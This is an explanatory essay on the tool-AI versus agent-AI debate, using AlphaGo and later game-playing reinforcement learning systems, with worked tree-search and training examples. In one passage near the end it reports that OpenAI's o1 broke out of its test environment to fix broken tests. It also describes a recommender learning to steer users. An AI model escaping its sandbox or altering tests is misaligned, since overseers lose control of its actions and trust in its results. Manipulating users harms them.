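# AlphaGo and Game-Playing Reinforcement Learning in the Debate over Tool AI and Agent AI

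## Tool AI, agent AI and the AlphaGo programs

A tool AI returns information, predictions or proposals and leaves the action to people, while an agent AI chooses and carries out actions itself in pursuit of an objective. Since about 2012, writers on AI safety have debated whether people could avoid the worst dangers of advanced AI by building only tools, and whether anyone would stick to tools if agents worked better.

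AlphaGo, a program from the London company DeepMind, became part of that argument in 2016, when it beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players of the board game Go. The essayist Gwern Branwen counted AlphaGo as evidence that agents will outcompete tools. The engineer Eric Drexler later replied that such programs are bounded services.

### Karnofsky's proposal

Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, popularized the idea of tool AI. Donors kept asking GiveWell about the Singularity Institute, a small research group that hoped to work out how to give a vastly powerful AI goals compatible with human ones. Karnofsky (2012) explained in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* why GiveWell would not recommend the institute. One of his objections was that it assumed an advanced AI would be an agent.

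His counterexample was Google Maps. As he understood it, the program scores several routes on things like distance and likely traffic, then displays the best one. The user can change a setting to get a different route, and still has to do the driving. He put the chess engine Rybka and IBM's Watson in the same class. Watson did act as an agent on the television quiz *Jeopardy!*, but its makers could as easily have had it list its top answers with a score beside each. So game-playing programs already served as examples of tools in this debate four years before AlphaGo.

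Karnofsky made the distinction precise with two sets of instructions. Both the agent and the tool first calculate which action A would maximise some parameter P, given a fixed body of data D. The agent then executes A, while the tool summarises the calculation for a person, including what A is, what it would probably lead to, and which other actions also score well. Programmers can choose which second step to write wherever they can separate the calculation from what follows it. Karnofsky thought they nearly always could, though he was not highly confident that intelligence in general divides up this way.

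He thought a tool would be much safer than an agent, although he did not claim it would be safe, mainly because it would have no motive to deceive. A tool might misread a question and rank the wrong option first, but he argued that it would have no overarching "want" that a trick could serve. People could therefore examine its reasoning without fear of deliberate manipulation. They could also use it to test, by experiment, any goal they were thinking of giving to an agent later. By contrast, he put the chance of disaster above 90% if people switched on an all-powerful agent whose goals 100 experts had checked.

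Some people had also told Karnofsky that developers would build agents anyway, to gain power before their rivals did. He answered that developers that reckless would not bother with the institute's theory of safe goals either, so security measures would be needed to stop them. That is a fair answer to the institute, but it does not rule out the possibility that agents confer an advantage, and he offered no evidence either way.

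### How AlphaGo picks a move

Go has simple rules, which DeepMind's chief executive Hassabis (2016) described in *AlphaGo*, his announcement of the program. Two players take turns placing black and white stones on a board, trying to capture the other side's stones or surround empty space. The full board is a grid of 19 by 19 lines. A typical position allows about 250 legal moves and a game lasts about 150 moves, so no computer can search every possible game.

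*Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang et al., 2016) analyzes one position to show how AlphaGo selects a move. The position comes from an informal game against Fan Hui, the European champion, in which AlphaGo is Black and has the next move.

The program starts with a policy, a neural network that takes in the board and gives each legal move a probability. The network is a mathematical function with millions of adjustable parameters. DeepMind first trained it by imitation learning, adjusting the parameters on about 30 million positions from strong players' online games until it predicted the human's move 57% of the time. For the Fan Hui position, its output amounts to a map of the board with a percentage on each plausible point.

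A second network produces the value estimate, a prediction of the final result from a given position. The program can run this network on every position Black could reach by adding one stone, and estimate the chance of winning from each.

Tree search then looks ahead. AlphaGo runs many simulations from the position on the board, each following one possible line of play. At every step of a line the simulation takes the move $a$ in position $s$ that maximises

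$$Q(s,a) + u(s,a), \qquad u(s,a) \propto \frac{P(s,a)}{1+N(s,a)}$$

Here $Q$ is the average result of earlier simulations that went through that move, $P$ is the policy's probability for it, and $N$ is the number of times the search has tried it. Early on, the bonus $u$ steers the search towards moves that the policy rates as likely. The bonus shrinks as $N$ grows, so the search then depends more on $Q$. At the end of each line, AlphaGo averages the value estimate with the outcome of one very fast playout to the end of the game, and it uses the result to update $Q$ for every move along the line. When the search stops, the program plays the move with the most visits.

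AlphaGo's search also predicts the moves that will follow. Fan Hui did not play the reply it had predicted, but in his commentary after the game he said he preferred that reply.

That published breakdown is very close to the display Karnofsky wanted from a tool. It shows the recommended action, the alternatives with their scores, and the likely next steps. DeepMind could have shown it to a human player as advice. For AlphaGo at least, Karnofsky was right that the calculation can be cleanly separated from the execution.

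The lookahead makes the program much stronger. The policy playing alone rated 1,517 Elo, while the complete program on a single machine rated 2,890. On this scale, a gap of 230 points means that the stronger side wins about 79% of games.

In self-play, a program produces its own practice games by playing against itself. In reinforcement learning, training adjusts the program's choices according to a score for their results. DeepMind began with a copy of the imitating policy and had it play earlier versions of itself, scoring +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. After each batch of games, it adjusted the parameters slightly to make moves from won games more likely and moves from lost games less likely. This took a day, and the new policy beat the purely imitative one in more than 80% of their games. Yet the imitative policy worked better as a guide for the tree search. Silver and colleagues presumed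 that this was because people consider a varied set of promising moves, while reinforcement learning concentrates on a single best one. The value estimate, however, was better when it came from the reinforcement-trained player. The program that beat Fan Hui therefore learned from both human moves and trial and error.

### Four things that "agent" can mean

The word "agent" runs together at least four properties, and AlphaGo has them in very different degrees.

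In the least demanding sense, an agent is a program that chooses moves by working out which option scores best. AlphaGo does this, and so does Google Maps, since both of Karnofsky's instruction sets begin with this step. An agent in this sense can therefore also be a tool in Karnofsky's sense.

Learning from results concerns how a program came to work as it does. AlphaGo's reinforcement learning is a clear example. But the search that picks a move doesn't change the networks' parameters, so during a game AlphaGo is a frozen system, meaning that it no longer learns. A program can also learn from results without having any power to act. If a map company tuned its route scores according to whether drivers actually arrived sooner, its program would learn from results without controlling a car.

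The step "execute action A" adds acting in the world without approval, and AlphaGo is an awkward case here. In Seoul, a DeepMind employee, Aja Huang, sat opposite Lee Sedol and transferred the moves between the program and the real board, according to the British Go Association's report on the games, *Google DeepMind Challenge Match*. But Huang's job was to relay the moves, not to vet them, so for practical purposes AlphaGo did act without approval, although its actions were limited to one Go board.

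An agent may also pursue lasting goals, which persist beyond the current task and give it a reason to make other things, including its users, serve them. AlphaGo does very little of this. Its score in training is zero until the last move of a game and depends only on who won. Its search covers only the game in progress, and it resigns when it estimates its chance of winning at under 10%.

Karnofsky's proposal ties acting and goals together, because he thought that a program has nothing that should be called wanting once programmers remove the execution step. AlphaGo shows that a system can act without lasting goals, since its moves took effect unreviewed and it had no aim beyond the game. It cannot show whether a system that only displays answers might still have lasting goals. AlphaGo's victories are evidence about choosing and learning, whereas the dangers that worried Karnofsky come mostly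 from unapproved action and lasting goals.

### From Fan Hui to MuZero

AlphaGo played Fan Hui in London on 5–9 October 2015, winning the five formal games 5–0 and five faster informal games 3–2. No program had previously beaten a professional at full-sized Go without a handicap, and many had thought doing so was at least a decade away.

Lee Sedol, who had won 18 world titles, was a far harder opponent, and he lost 4–1 in March 2016. Two moves from that match became famous. Google, DeepMind's parent company, put the chance of a human playing AlphaGo's move 37 in the second game at 1 in 10,000, and gave the same figure for Lee's move 78 in the fourth, the one game he won. Move 37 shows that a program that began by imitating people can choose a move that people would hardly ever make. IEEE Spectrum's *AlphaGo Wins Final Game In Match Against Champion Go Player* quotes the team leader, David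 Silver, as saying that the program itself had rated move 78 that unlikely. The move exposed a weakness in AlphaGo. TechCentral.ie reported Hassabis as saying that it made the program's earlier searching useless and that the program misjudged the position for a while. He added that networks trained through self-play will have gaps in their knowledge.

AlphaGo Zero, introduced in October 2017, used no human games. It started from random play and learned only by playing against itself. Silver and Hassabis (2017) explained in *AlphaGo Zero* that it used one network instead of two and no longer relied on fast playouts. After three days of training it beat the version that had defeated Lee by 100 games to 0. After 40 days it was also stronger than AlphaGo Master, which had beaten Ke Jie, the world number one.

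AlphaZero extended the same approach beyond Go two months later, and DeepMind published a fuller account in 2018. In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) applied one algorithm to chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess). In 100 games against the champion chess engine Stockfish, AlphaZero won 28, drew 72 and lost none, while examining about 80,000 positions a second compared with Stockfish's 70 million. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) credits AlphaZero as the first program to show that a system can be both general and strong. However, only the algorithm is general, because DeepMind trained a separate copy for each game and the copy that plays chess cannot play Go.

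Video games introduced hidden information and much longer contests. In 2019 DeepMind's AlphaStar played the strategy game StarCraft II, and OpenAI Five played Dota 2, in which two teams of five fight over a map that each side can see only in part. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) estimates that one game of Dota 2 requires about 20,000 successive choices. OpenAI Five used no tree search and sampled each action directly from its policy. On 13 April 2019, after ten months of training, it beat the world champions, Team OG, 2–0.

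The conditions were narrower than those of ordinary play. OpenAI Five supported only 17 of the game's 117 characters, the match excluded items that let a player control several units at once, and hand-written rules handled some decisions, such as the order of purchases. OpenAI then opened the system to the public for four days, and it won 99.4% of 7,257 games. That rate slightly overstates its strength, because the human players abandoned 3,140 of the games it won, some before play had properly begun. Still, only 29 of 3,193 teams beat it.

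MuZero, which DeepMind announced in November 2019 and published in *Nature* the following year, also removed the need to give the search the rules of the game. AlphaZero's search uses those rules to work out what position follows from a move. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) describes how MuZero learns its own model from experience. The model has to predict only what the search uses, namely the policy, the value and any immediate reward, and does not have to reproduce the board. MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess, shogi and Go. It also set a new record for average score across 57 Atari video games, beating the previous best program in 42 of them. Planning helped less in Atari than in Go. Extra search during play brought only slight gains and stopped helping at around 100 simulations a move, and the policy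 already did well without search. Schrittwieser and colleagues suggested that the learned model may have been less accurate in the Atari games. They did not apply the method to games with hidden information, such as poker.

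## The argument that agents will outcompete tools

Karnofsky's proposal depends on people being content with tools, and two of his critics doubted they would be. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2012) answered him for the Singularity Institute in *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’* and remarked in passing that most software acts without a person's permission. Gwern went much further in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, arguing that agents will beat tools both at answering questions and at acting on the answers.

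### Yudkowsky's reply to Karnofsky

Most of the reply concerns safety. Yudkowsky expected a tool to need much the same safety work as an agent, because both have to model the world, work out what the user wants and search for a plan. He also doubted that people could check the plans. If Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, recommended a pawn move as the only way to avoid losing, the full explanation would be a tree of billions of possible move sequences, so in practice you would have to trust the recommendation without checking it. Karnofsky suggested in the comments that a fixed routine, with no goal of its own, could print the plan and answer questions about it. Yudkowsky did not believe that a superhuman planner could produce explanations people understood without considering how they would react to different ones.

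Karnofsky had argued that AI would naturally develop as a source of suggestions, since most software works that way. Yudkowsky addressed this while explaining why the institute had not already discussed tool AI. He replied that people think most software makes suggestions because they only notice the software they interact with. Computers reallocate memory and cars adjust their fuel mix without waiting for approval, and trading programs place orders within microseconds. In his view, programmers usually leave people out because human advice costs too much or helps too little. He regarded chess programs that take human advice as an exception that survives mainly where people can still do something machines can't.

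This is a good answer to the claim that software is naturally advisory, but it settles little about advanced AI. Nobody needs to approve a memory allocation, because very little can go wrong. The examples do not show what people would do if approval protected them from a disaster. Yudkowsky himself allowed that a tool might be the best design, and he admitted he had made little progress in stating precisely what people gain by approving an AI's suggestions.

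### The premises of Gwern's essay

Gwern's essay first appeared in 2016, the year of the Lee Sedol match, and he has revised it since. It makes two separate arguments. The economic one runs roughly as follows:

1. People want results, and they value advice only as a way to get them.
2. When a person has to approve each action, that person's speed, cost and mistakes limit the whole process.
3. As the AI improves, the person causes a larger share of the delay and corrects fewer errors.
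4. Where people compete, those who remove the person will do better, and somebody will always be willing to try it.
5. People will therefore prefer agents to tools unless the agents are considerably worse.

The other argument is about learning:

6. Learning and prediction involve choices, such as which examples to study, how long to compute and which experiment to run.
7. A system that makes these choices itself, and improves them according to their results, will predict better than a system with fixed choices.
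8. An agent can always decline to act, so it can do anything that a tool can do.
9. The best agent will therefore be at least as intelligent as the best tool, and probably more so.

If Gwern is right that agents are both faster and more intelligent than tools, anyone who chooses a tool for safety gives up both advantages, which is why he calls the use of tools a highly unstable equilibrium. Much less follows from either argument alone. If agents are only faster, a government could keep using tools for questions that can wait a week and get answers as good as anyone's. If acting helps a system learn, but requiring a person's approval after training barely slows it down, developers could train an agent and then use it as an adviser.

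### The cost of keeping a person in the loop

The second premise rests on Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering about the limits of speeding up one part of a process. If a person takes up a share $h$ of the time for each decision, and the machine's part becomes $s$ times faster, the whole process speeds up by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{h + (1-h)/s}$$

which can never exceed $1/h$. Gwern's example is high-frequency trading, where a person who accounts for half the delay would prevent the system from ever running more than twice as fast.

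The same arithmetic supports the third premise. If the program and the person each take ten seconds, removing the person doubles the speed. If the program improves to one second and the person still takes ten, removing the person makes the process eleven times faster.

Gwern also argues that requiring human approval can make decisions worse as well as slower. His example is "advanced chess", in which people play with the help of chess programs. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. By the early 2000s, the human players, many of them not grandmasters, mostly picked among moves that the program suggested, and their choices still helped them win. From about 2007, human mistakes, including clicks on the wrong square, increasingly decided games. People now mostly contribute by preparing opening moves in advance. This is his best evidence, because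 it shows that human approval went from useful to harmful as the programs improved.

Another of Gwern's examples is YouTube, which replaced a system that predicted the next video with one trained by a reinforcement learning algorithm called REINFORCE. According to Gwern, the work's lead author called it the site's largest single launch improvement in two years. But viewers still decide what to watch, so the new recommender is still a tool by the definition in this debate, and the example doesn't show an agent outcompeting a tool. The new system differed in that it learned from the later effects of its recommendations. This is awkward for Karnofsky too, because he thought a tool would have no reason to influence its users. The recommender improved by learning to do so, and the same engineer said that "we can really lead the users toward a different state".

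Gwern accepts that regulation and the fear of rare disasters could slow or even stop the adoption of agents. He argues only that the pressure to adopt them will always be there. His example of trading firms shows why some people might resist that pressure. These firms can't keep many people in the loop, so when a program goes wrong, as one did at Knight Capital, people may struggle to find the fault before the losses mount.

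### Drexler's distinction between tactics and strategy

Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, agrees with much of this. He expects competition to push people into handing over decisions that AI systems make better than they do, taking speed and quality together. He calls such decisions tactical and gives missile defence and financial trading as examples.

Drexler thinks quality matters more than speed in strategic decisions. People can deliberate slowly over a plan that machines or soldiers then carry out quickly, as the United States has done by planning and revising its nuclear strategy over decades, even though that strategy includes very fast responses. An AI that can make an excellent decision can also offer people a set of excellent options. Drexler therefore expects senior decision makers to keep their authority without losing competitiveness. Giving it up would bring them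 growing risks and shrinking benefits, unless they were highly confident that the AI's choices would match human preferences.

He has the stronger argument on speed. Amdahl's law matters only when the person takes up a large share of the total time. If a company's board spends a week on a decision that commits the company for five years, removing the board would save less than half a percent of that time. The company can still let software change its prices every minute.

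Advanced chess makes it harder for Drexler to defend his position on the quality of decisions. Its players also chose from a menu of excellent options, and eventually they did worse than if they had accepted the program's top-ranked move. Drexler's remark that the criteria for strategic decisions may be ambiguous offers a possible answer. Everyone agrees on what counts as winning at chess, so a person's preferences add nothing, but a country deciding how much risk to accept for the sake of growth has no such agreed measure, and people have to supply one.

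But most real strategies mix questions about values with questions about facts. A minister may be entitled to decide what a policy should achieve and still be worse than the AI at predicting whether it will work. A minister who overruled the AI's prediction would then lose ground to a rival who accepted it. Drexler also says that a leader under time pressure could scan the menu and make a quick gut choice, or approve in advance a strategy that allows great flexibility in an emergency. Either would keep the leader formally in charge, but with little of the checking that Karnofsky wanted a person to do.

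Drexler's and Gwern's predictions may therefore both be right. Leaders could keep the top decisions, as Drexler expects, while competition removes people from nearly all the decisions below those, as Gwern expects. How safe that would be depends on how much damage the lower-level decisions can do when nobody reviews them.

### Choosing what to learn from

Gwern considers the learning argument the more important of the two. It depends on a very broad idea of action, which includes a network focusing on one part of an image or choosing to compute for longer on a hard question, a training program selecting the next batch of examples, and, finally, experiments in the outside world. He sees no hard boundary between an algorithm and its environment, only many layers, and he thinks a system can do more as it controls more of them.

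Some of the gains are large. To show the benefit of choosing one's own examples, Gwern cites a 2010 survey by Settles, which includes results for a toy problem. In a standard version of the problem, a program must find the point between 0 and 1 where the correct label changes from "no" to "yes". If the examples are drawn at random, it needs on the order of $1/\varepsilon$ of them to locate the point to within $\varepsilon$. If it can choose them, it asks about the middle, discards the half that cannot contain the point, and repeats, so it needs only about $\log_2(1/\varepsilon)$ examples. For an accuracy of one in a thousand, that is about 10 examples instead of roughly 1,000.

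So the seventh premise is well supported, at least for this kind of choice. But a program that asks for ten labels is not much of an agent. A person could quickly approve all ten questions, and the finished program would still only give answers. Attention and adjustable computing time also add little agency. They involve choosing, and often learning from results, but they happen inside the machine and don't let the system act without approval. Much of the essay's technical evidence is of this kind.

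His example of a robot arm is closer to what people worry about. Picking up an object takes a long series of precise movements, so a collection of random movements would probably contain no successful grips. A program that studied only that collection would have nothing to learn from. To learn the task, a program has to try its best guess, see what happens, and try again from there. People could supply recordings of successful attempts, but only for tasks they have already mastered.

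### Where Go enters the essay

Gwern mentions Go in four places, each time to support the learning argument. In his economic argument, he uses chess as the example and doesn't mention AlphaGo.

In the part about actions in an outside environment, Gwern uses AlphaGo to illustrate the seventh premise. He writes that AlphaGo began as a pure tool AI that predicted human moves, and that self-play then "boosted it from professional player to superhuman level". He adds that self-play let the networks explore positions that were not in the human games.

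Much of the improvement came from adding tree search. Self-play contributed mainly through the value estimate, so that account overstates its role.

He also calls the imitating network a tool because of how it learned, whereas Karnofsky distinguished tools from agents by what a program does with its answer. So AlphaGo's training allows a comparison between two ways of learning, but not between a tool and an agent.

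Gwern also lists tree search earlier in the essay, among ways to improve a network's output as a whole. He gives winning as one example of what such a search can maximise, and the citations there appear to include the AlphaGo papers. This example also supports the seventh premise, since the search selects which continuations get more computing time. AlphaGo would make this internal choice in the same way if it were only giving advice.

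The third mention is a thought experiment about training a Go program on randomly generated boards, judging each move by letting two random players finish the game. Gwern says this would work far worse than training on positions from human games, because good play is a tiny part of all possible play and exploration has to home in on it. That is surely true, but the human games are also a fixed set of data, so the example shows that it matters who did the exploring but leaves open whether the program has to do it.

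A footnote discusses ladders, in which one player chases a group of stones diagonally across the board while the other tries to escape. Strong players can see in advance how the chase will end, so they rarely play out a hopeless one. A program trained only on their games may not have learned how to respond when an opponent starts one. Gwern says that an agent will have encountered such positions through exploration or adversarial training and learned the right replies.

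He cites a 2010 result by Ross and Bagnell on how badly this can go. Suppose an imitating program makes a mistake with probability $\varepsilon$ at each of $T$ steps, and that in the worst case one mistake puts it somewhere so unfamiliar that it also gets every later step wrong. For small $\varepsilon$, the expected number of bad steps is roughly

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \varepsilon\,(T-t) \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\varepsilon T^2$$

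A program that makes one mistake per 1,000 steps would take about 11 bad steps on average over 150 steps if it could not recover from a mistake, but only 0.15 if it could recover at once. Self-play has the advantage of giving a program practice in recovering from its own mistakes, and this is probably the best reason in the essay to expect an agent's training to produce a better predictor. But self-play covers the positions that the program tends to reach against itself, so it leaves gaps too, as Hassabis acknowledged after Lee Sedol's one win.

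### Does the conclusion follow?

Gwern writes that agents will "by definition be better at actions" than tools, but an agent is defined only as a system that takes actions. If AlphaGo had recommended its moves to a player who always followed its advice, the games would have been identical. An agent has an advantage over a tool when approval takes too long or when people overrule good advice, and how often that happens depends on the activity.

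The eighth premise is part of what he calls a trivial proof. Write $\mathcal{T}$ for everything a tool could do and $\mathcal{A}$ for everything an agent could do, and let $V$ measure performance. An agent can limit itself to communicating, so $\mathcal{T}$ is contained in $\mathcal{A}$, and therefore

$$\max_{\mathcal{A}} V \;\geq\; \max_{\mathcal{T}} V$$

The mathematics is fine, but it concerns the best possible systems. Training has to find a good system among the possible ones, and a larger set can be harder to search. Gwern acknowledges this difficulty, saying that the agent needs enough data to learn when to stop acting, and a long enough future for the gains from exploring to exceed the losses. He also says that reinforcement learning is a terrible way to learn anything complex from scratch. The inequality also allows for a tie, so a reader could accept the proof and still believe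 that tools and agents are equally intelligent.

The proof also leaves out the person who uses the tool, who may know things that the AI doesn't. An agent working alone can't necessarily do everything that a tool and a person can do together. The proof holds again if the agent can consult the person whenever it likes, since it could choose to ask every time. But it then shows that a good agent would decide when to ask at least as well as a fixed rule would. That may well be true, but people who insist on human approval don't yet trust the AI to make that decision.

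A system that learns by acting also doesn't have to act alone once people use it. A frozen program like AlphaGo can just as well give advice, and in effect people now use such programs that way, learning from the programs' moves but still choosing their own. Silver and Sutton (2025) mention in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* that AlphaZero discovered new strategies that changed how humans play chess and Go.

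Some writers doubt that developers can separate training from use so neatly. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, which accompanies a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, says that AIs become more driven and more like agents as developers train them to be more effective. One example it gives is OpenAI's language model o1, which broke out of its test environment to fix some broken tests. If that is the general pattern, a developer can't simply train an agent and then restrict it to giving advice, because the training that makes it skilled also makes it pursue goals. AlphaGo doesn't support this argument, since it pursued nothing beyond the game. The o1 case gives it some support, but o1 already had the means to act, so the case is weaker evidence about systems that can only display text.

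Stuart Armstrong's *Tools want to become agents* (2014) has a similar slogan but a different argument. If someone asks a tool for the best way to achieve a goal with the resources they have, those resources include the tool itself. It may be smarter than anything else they have, so the best plan may well be to let it act as an agent. This argument doesn't depend on competition or on agents learning better than tools. A person would still have to accept the plan, which again raises Yudkowsky's worry about advice that nobody can check.

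### Silver and Sutton on learning from experience

Training and use are easy to separate in Go because a computer can simulate the game perfectly. Practice takes only computing time, and no one gets hurt when the program loses. A system that could learn a skill only in the real world would have to take real actions before it was any good at that skill.

David Silver, who led the AlphaGo team, and Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, expect this kind of learning to dominate. They describe the game programs as products of an "era of simulation", whose methods did not carry over from closed problems with one precise reward to open-ended real-world problems. In the "era of human data" that followed, language models learned from huge amounts of human writing and became far more general, but Silver and Sutton think they lost the ability to discover knowledge for themselves.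 They want the next systems to combine that ability with the generality of language models.

For several years, systems that learned mostly from a fixed stock of text could do a far wider range of tasks than the game-playing agents. This counts against a strong reading of Gwern's learning argument. Gwern's partial answer is that so much of this text records people acting that a model trained to predict it can also imitate agents. He says the danger of agent-like behaviour in tools seemed mostly theoretical to him until he saw how well the language model GPT-3 did this. Even so, these systems gained much of their ability by predicting fixed data.

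Silver and Sutton cite AlphaProof, a DeepMind program that reached a medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, as evidence that experience adds to what a system can learn from human data. AlphaProof started with about 100,000 formal proofs by human mathematicians, then generated 100 million more by working with a program that checks proofs. As in Go, the system can practice freely and each attempt can be checked exactly. The example shows that the method works beyond games, though still inside a closed problem.

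Silver and Sutton propose that agents learn over months or years instead of in short conversations, act through computers and laboratory equipment, and receive rewards based on measured consequences. At present, people often rate an AI's answer before anyone knows how it turned out, which Silver and Sutton call prejudgement. They argue that this limits how well a system can perform, because it can't discover a good idea that its raters fail to appreciate. A person who eats a cake and reports that it was tasty gives the system better information than an expert who only reads the recipe.

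None of this has to be an argument against tool AI. They oppose dependence on human data, and several of their examples are advisers. A health assistant might recommend more sleep, see from the user's watch whether it helped, and improve its next recommendation. The user decides whether to go to bed, so the assistant would count as a tool even though it learns continually from experience.

Silver and Sutton's point about prejudgement also applies to approval, although they don't say so, because someone who approves an action in advance judges it before seeing the results. A cautious Go player with a veto might well have blocked AlphaGo's move 37. Wherever people reject plans they don't understand, a tool can achieve only what its users already find plausible, while an agent without that restriction may find something better or something much worse. Silver and Sutton concede that people have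 fewer opportunities to intervene when agents pursue long-term goals by themselves, and that moving away from human ways of thinking may make AI harder to interpret.

Proponents of agents also see advantages for safety. A fixed system can become badly suited to a changing world, while one that keeps learning could detect that it is upsetting people and adjust. Its reward could also change if people object to what it is doing. These hopes are reasonable, but they depend on mistakes being small enough to correct afterwards, and approval in advance is most valuable for mistakes that are too large for that.

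Silver has since founded a company, Ineffable Intelligence, to pursue the idea. Kahn (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence adds 6 "cofounders," hiring from Google DeepMind and InstaDeep*, reports that the company aims to build superintelligence through reinforcement learning and raised $1.1 billion in April 2026 at a $5 billion valuation. Three of the people who joined in September had worked with Silver on AlphaStar. The venture capital firm Sequoia is an investor. In *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, Sequoia partners Huang and Lin describe a system that uses no pre-training or imitation and learns from the consequences of its actions "in a world built to teach it".

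That last phrase suggests an artificial world, at least to begin with. If so, the plan is closer to AlphaGo Zero than to an agent acting freely in a hospital or a bank, and people could still decide afterwards how much freedom to give the result. Sutton seems less confident in artificial worlds. In Sequoia's podcast *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, he and Khurram Javed, his co-founder at Oak Lab, argue that the world is vastly more complex than any simulator. They think a system has to keep learning while people use it, so a frozen adviser would steadily fall behind. This would rule out freezing the system but not requiring human approval.

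So far the investment is better evidence of confidence in Silver than of the method's merit. Stanciuc (2026), in *AlphaGo’s David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud*, noted in June that Silver's company had no product. FutureSearch, in *How Long Will David Silver's Ineffable Intelligence Stay Dark?*, gives a median forecast of early 2028 for the company's first public result and expects it will most likely come from games or simulated environments, where an agent can practice as easily as AlphaGo did.

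## How AlphaGo Zero learns from its own play

AlphaGo Zero is a good test of Gwern's learning argument because it generated all of its own training data. In the version of AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol, the value network already learned from fast games that the whole program had played against itself, and DeepMind repeated that process several times. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* calls this an initial step towards AlphaGo Zero's algorithm.

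AlphaGo Zero's network suggests moves and predicts the winner, and a tree search uses those outputs to find better moves. The program plays itself using the search and records which moves the search ranked highest and which side won. Training then adjusts the network to predict both, which improves the next round of searches.

### The network and the search

The network takes in the stones on the board now and after each of the previous seven moves, along with whose turn it is. It needs the history because Go forbids some repeated positions, and the current stones alone don't show which. It then computes

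$$(p, v) = f_\theta(s)$$

where $s$ is the position and $\theta$ stands for all the network's adjustable parameters. The output $p$ is a list of 362 probabilities, one for each point on the board and one for passing. The output $v$ is a number between −1 and +1 that predicts the result for the player about to move, with +1 meaning a certain win.

DeepMind initialized $\theta$ randomly, so both outputs were useless at first. Real information comes from the winner of each game and from simulations that reach the end of a game, which use the true score instead of the network's estimate.

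For each move the program runs 1,600 simulations, which takes about 0.4 seconds. As in AlphaGo, each simulation follows one line of play, and at each position $s$ along the way it takes the move $a$ with the highest value of

$$Q(s,a) + c\,P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(s,b)}}{1+N(s,a)}$$

As before, $Q$ is the move's average result so far, $P$ is the network's probability for the move (its prior) and $N$ is the number of times the move has been tried. The sum runs over every move $b$ available in the position, so it is the total number of tries so far. The constant $c$ sets how strongly the search favours moves it has rarely tried.

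When a simulation reaches a position that isn't in the tree yet, the network evaluates it. The program adds the position to the tree and stores $p$ as the priors for the moves there. Then, for every move on the path, it adds one to $N$ and uses $v$ to update $Q$, reversing the sign of $v$ for the opponent's moves.

*Accelerating Monte-Carlo Tree Search with Optimized Posterior Policies* (Frankston and Howard, 2026) uses a one-player toy game to show why looking ahead helps. Going left ends the game with a score of 1. Going right leads to a second choice, between −3 and 2. A player who expected to make that second choice at random would value going right at −0.5 and go left. A player who searches ahead to the second choice sees that 2 is available and goes right.

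### One step of the search

Suppose the search is choosing among three moves, with $c = 1$. It has made 16 visits so far, and the square root of 16 is 4.

| Move | Prior $P$ | Visits $N$ | Average value $Q$ | Bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 10 | 0.50 | 0.6 × 4/11 ≈ 0.22 | 0.72 |
| B | 0.3 | 5 | 0.55 | 0.3 × 4/6 = 0.20 | 0.75 |
| C | 0.1 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.1 × 4/2 = 0.20 | 1.00 |

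The search tries C next, although the network gave it the lowest prior probability. C's visit returned a good value, and because the search has visited it only once, its bonus is about as large as the other moves' despite the low prior.

If the next simulation of C returns only 0.20, C's average drops to 0.50 and its score to about 0.64, so the search picks B next. If instead every further simulation of C returns 0.80, the search picks C 16 times in a row. By then B's bonus, which grows with the total number of visits, has increased enough for B's score to catch up with C's. The visit counts are then 10, 5 and 17.

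### From visit counts to a training target

When the search stops, the program converts the visits into probabilities:

$$\pi(a) = \frac{N(s,a)^{1/\tau}}{\sum_b N(s,b)^{1/\tau}}$$

With the temperature $\tau$ set to 1, these are each move's share of the visits. If the search above stopped at 10, 5 and 17 visits, the shares would be 31%, 16% and 53%, compared with the network's original probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%. Training moves the network's probabilities towards the new shares, so it gives C a higher probability next time.

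For the first 30 moves of a training game, the program picks its move at random according to these shares, which gives it a variety of positions to learn from. After that it plays the most visited move. It also mixes random noise into the priors for the current position, so that the search may try moves the network would otherwise rule out.

Once the game is over, the program stores three things for each position: the position $s$, the search probabilities $\pi$, and the result $z$, which is +1 if the player whose turn it was went on to win and −1 if that player lost. Training adjusts $\theta$ to reduce the loss

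$$\ell = (z-v)^2 - \pi\cdot\log p + \lambda\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

The first term penalises wrong predictions of the winner. If the network predicted 0.4, the term is 0.36 if the player won and 1.96 if the player lost. The second term is the sum, over all moves, of the target probability times the logarithm of the network's probability, with the sign reversed. It is smallest when $p$ equals $\pi$. In the example, it starts at 1.57 and would fall to 0.99 if the network matched the target exactly. The last term is the sum of the squares of all the parameters, multiplied by a small constant $\lambda$, here 0.0001. It discourages extreme parameters and helps to prevent overfitting, in which a network memorises its training games instead of learning patterns that hold in new ones.

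The best network so far plays against itself in batches of 25,000 games, and training draws positions at random from the latest 500,000 games. After every 1,000 updates, the new network plays 400 games against the current best and replaces it if it wins more than 55% of them. The three-day run produced 4.9 million games.

AlphaGo Zero's network trains on the share of visits the search gave each move, not just on the move the search chose. *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (Anthony, Tian and Barber, 2017) presents essentially the same algorithm, developed independently of DeepMind, and compares the two training targets in Hex, a board game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides. One network learned to predict the search's chosen move and another learned the visit shares. Both failed to predict the chosen move in about 47% of positions, yet the second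 was about 50 Elo points stronger. Training on visit shares barely penalizes a network for confusing two moves that are almost equally good, so the network can be more accurate where the choice matters.

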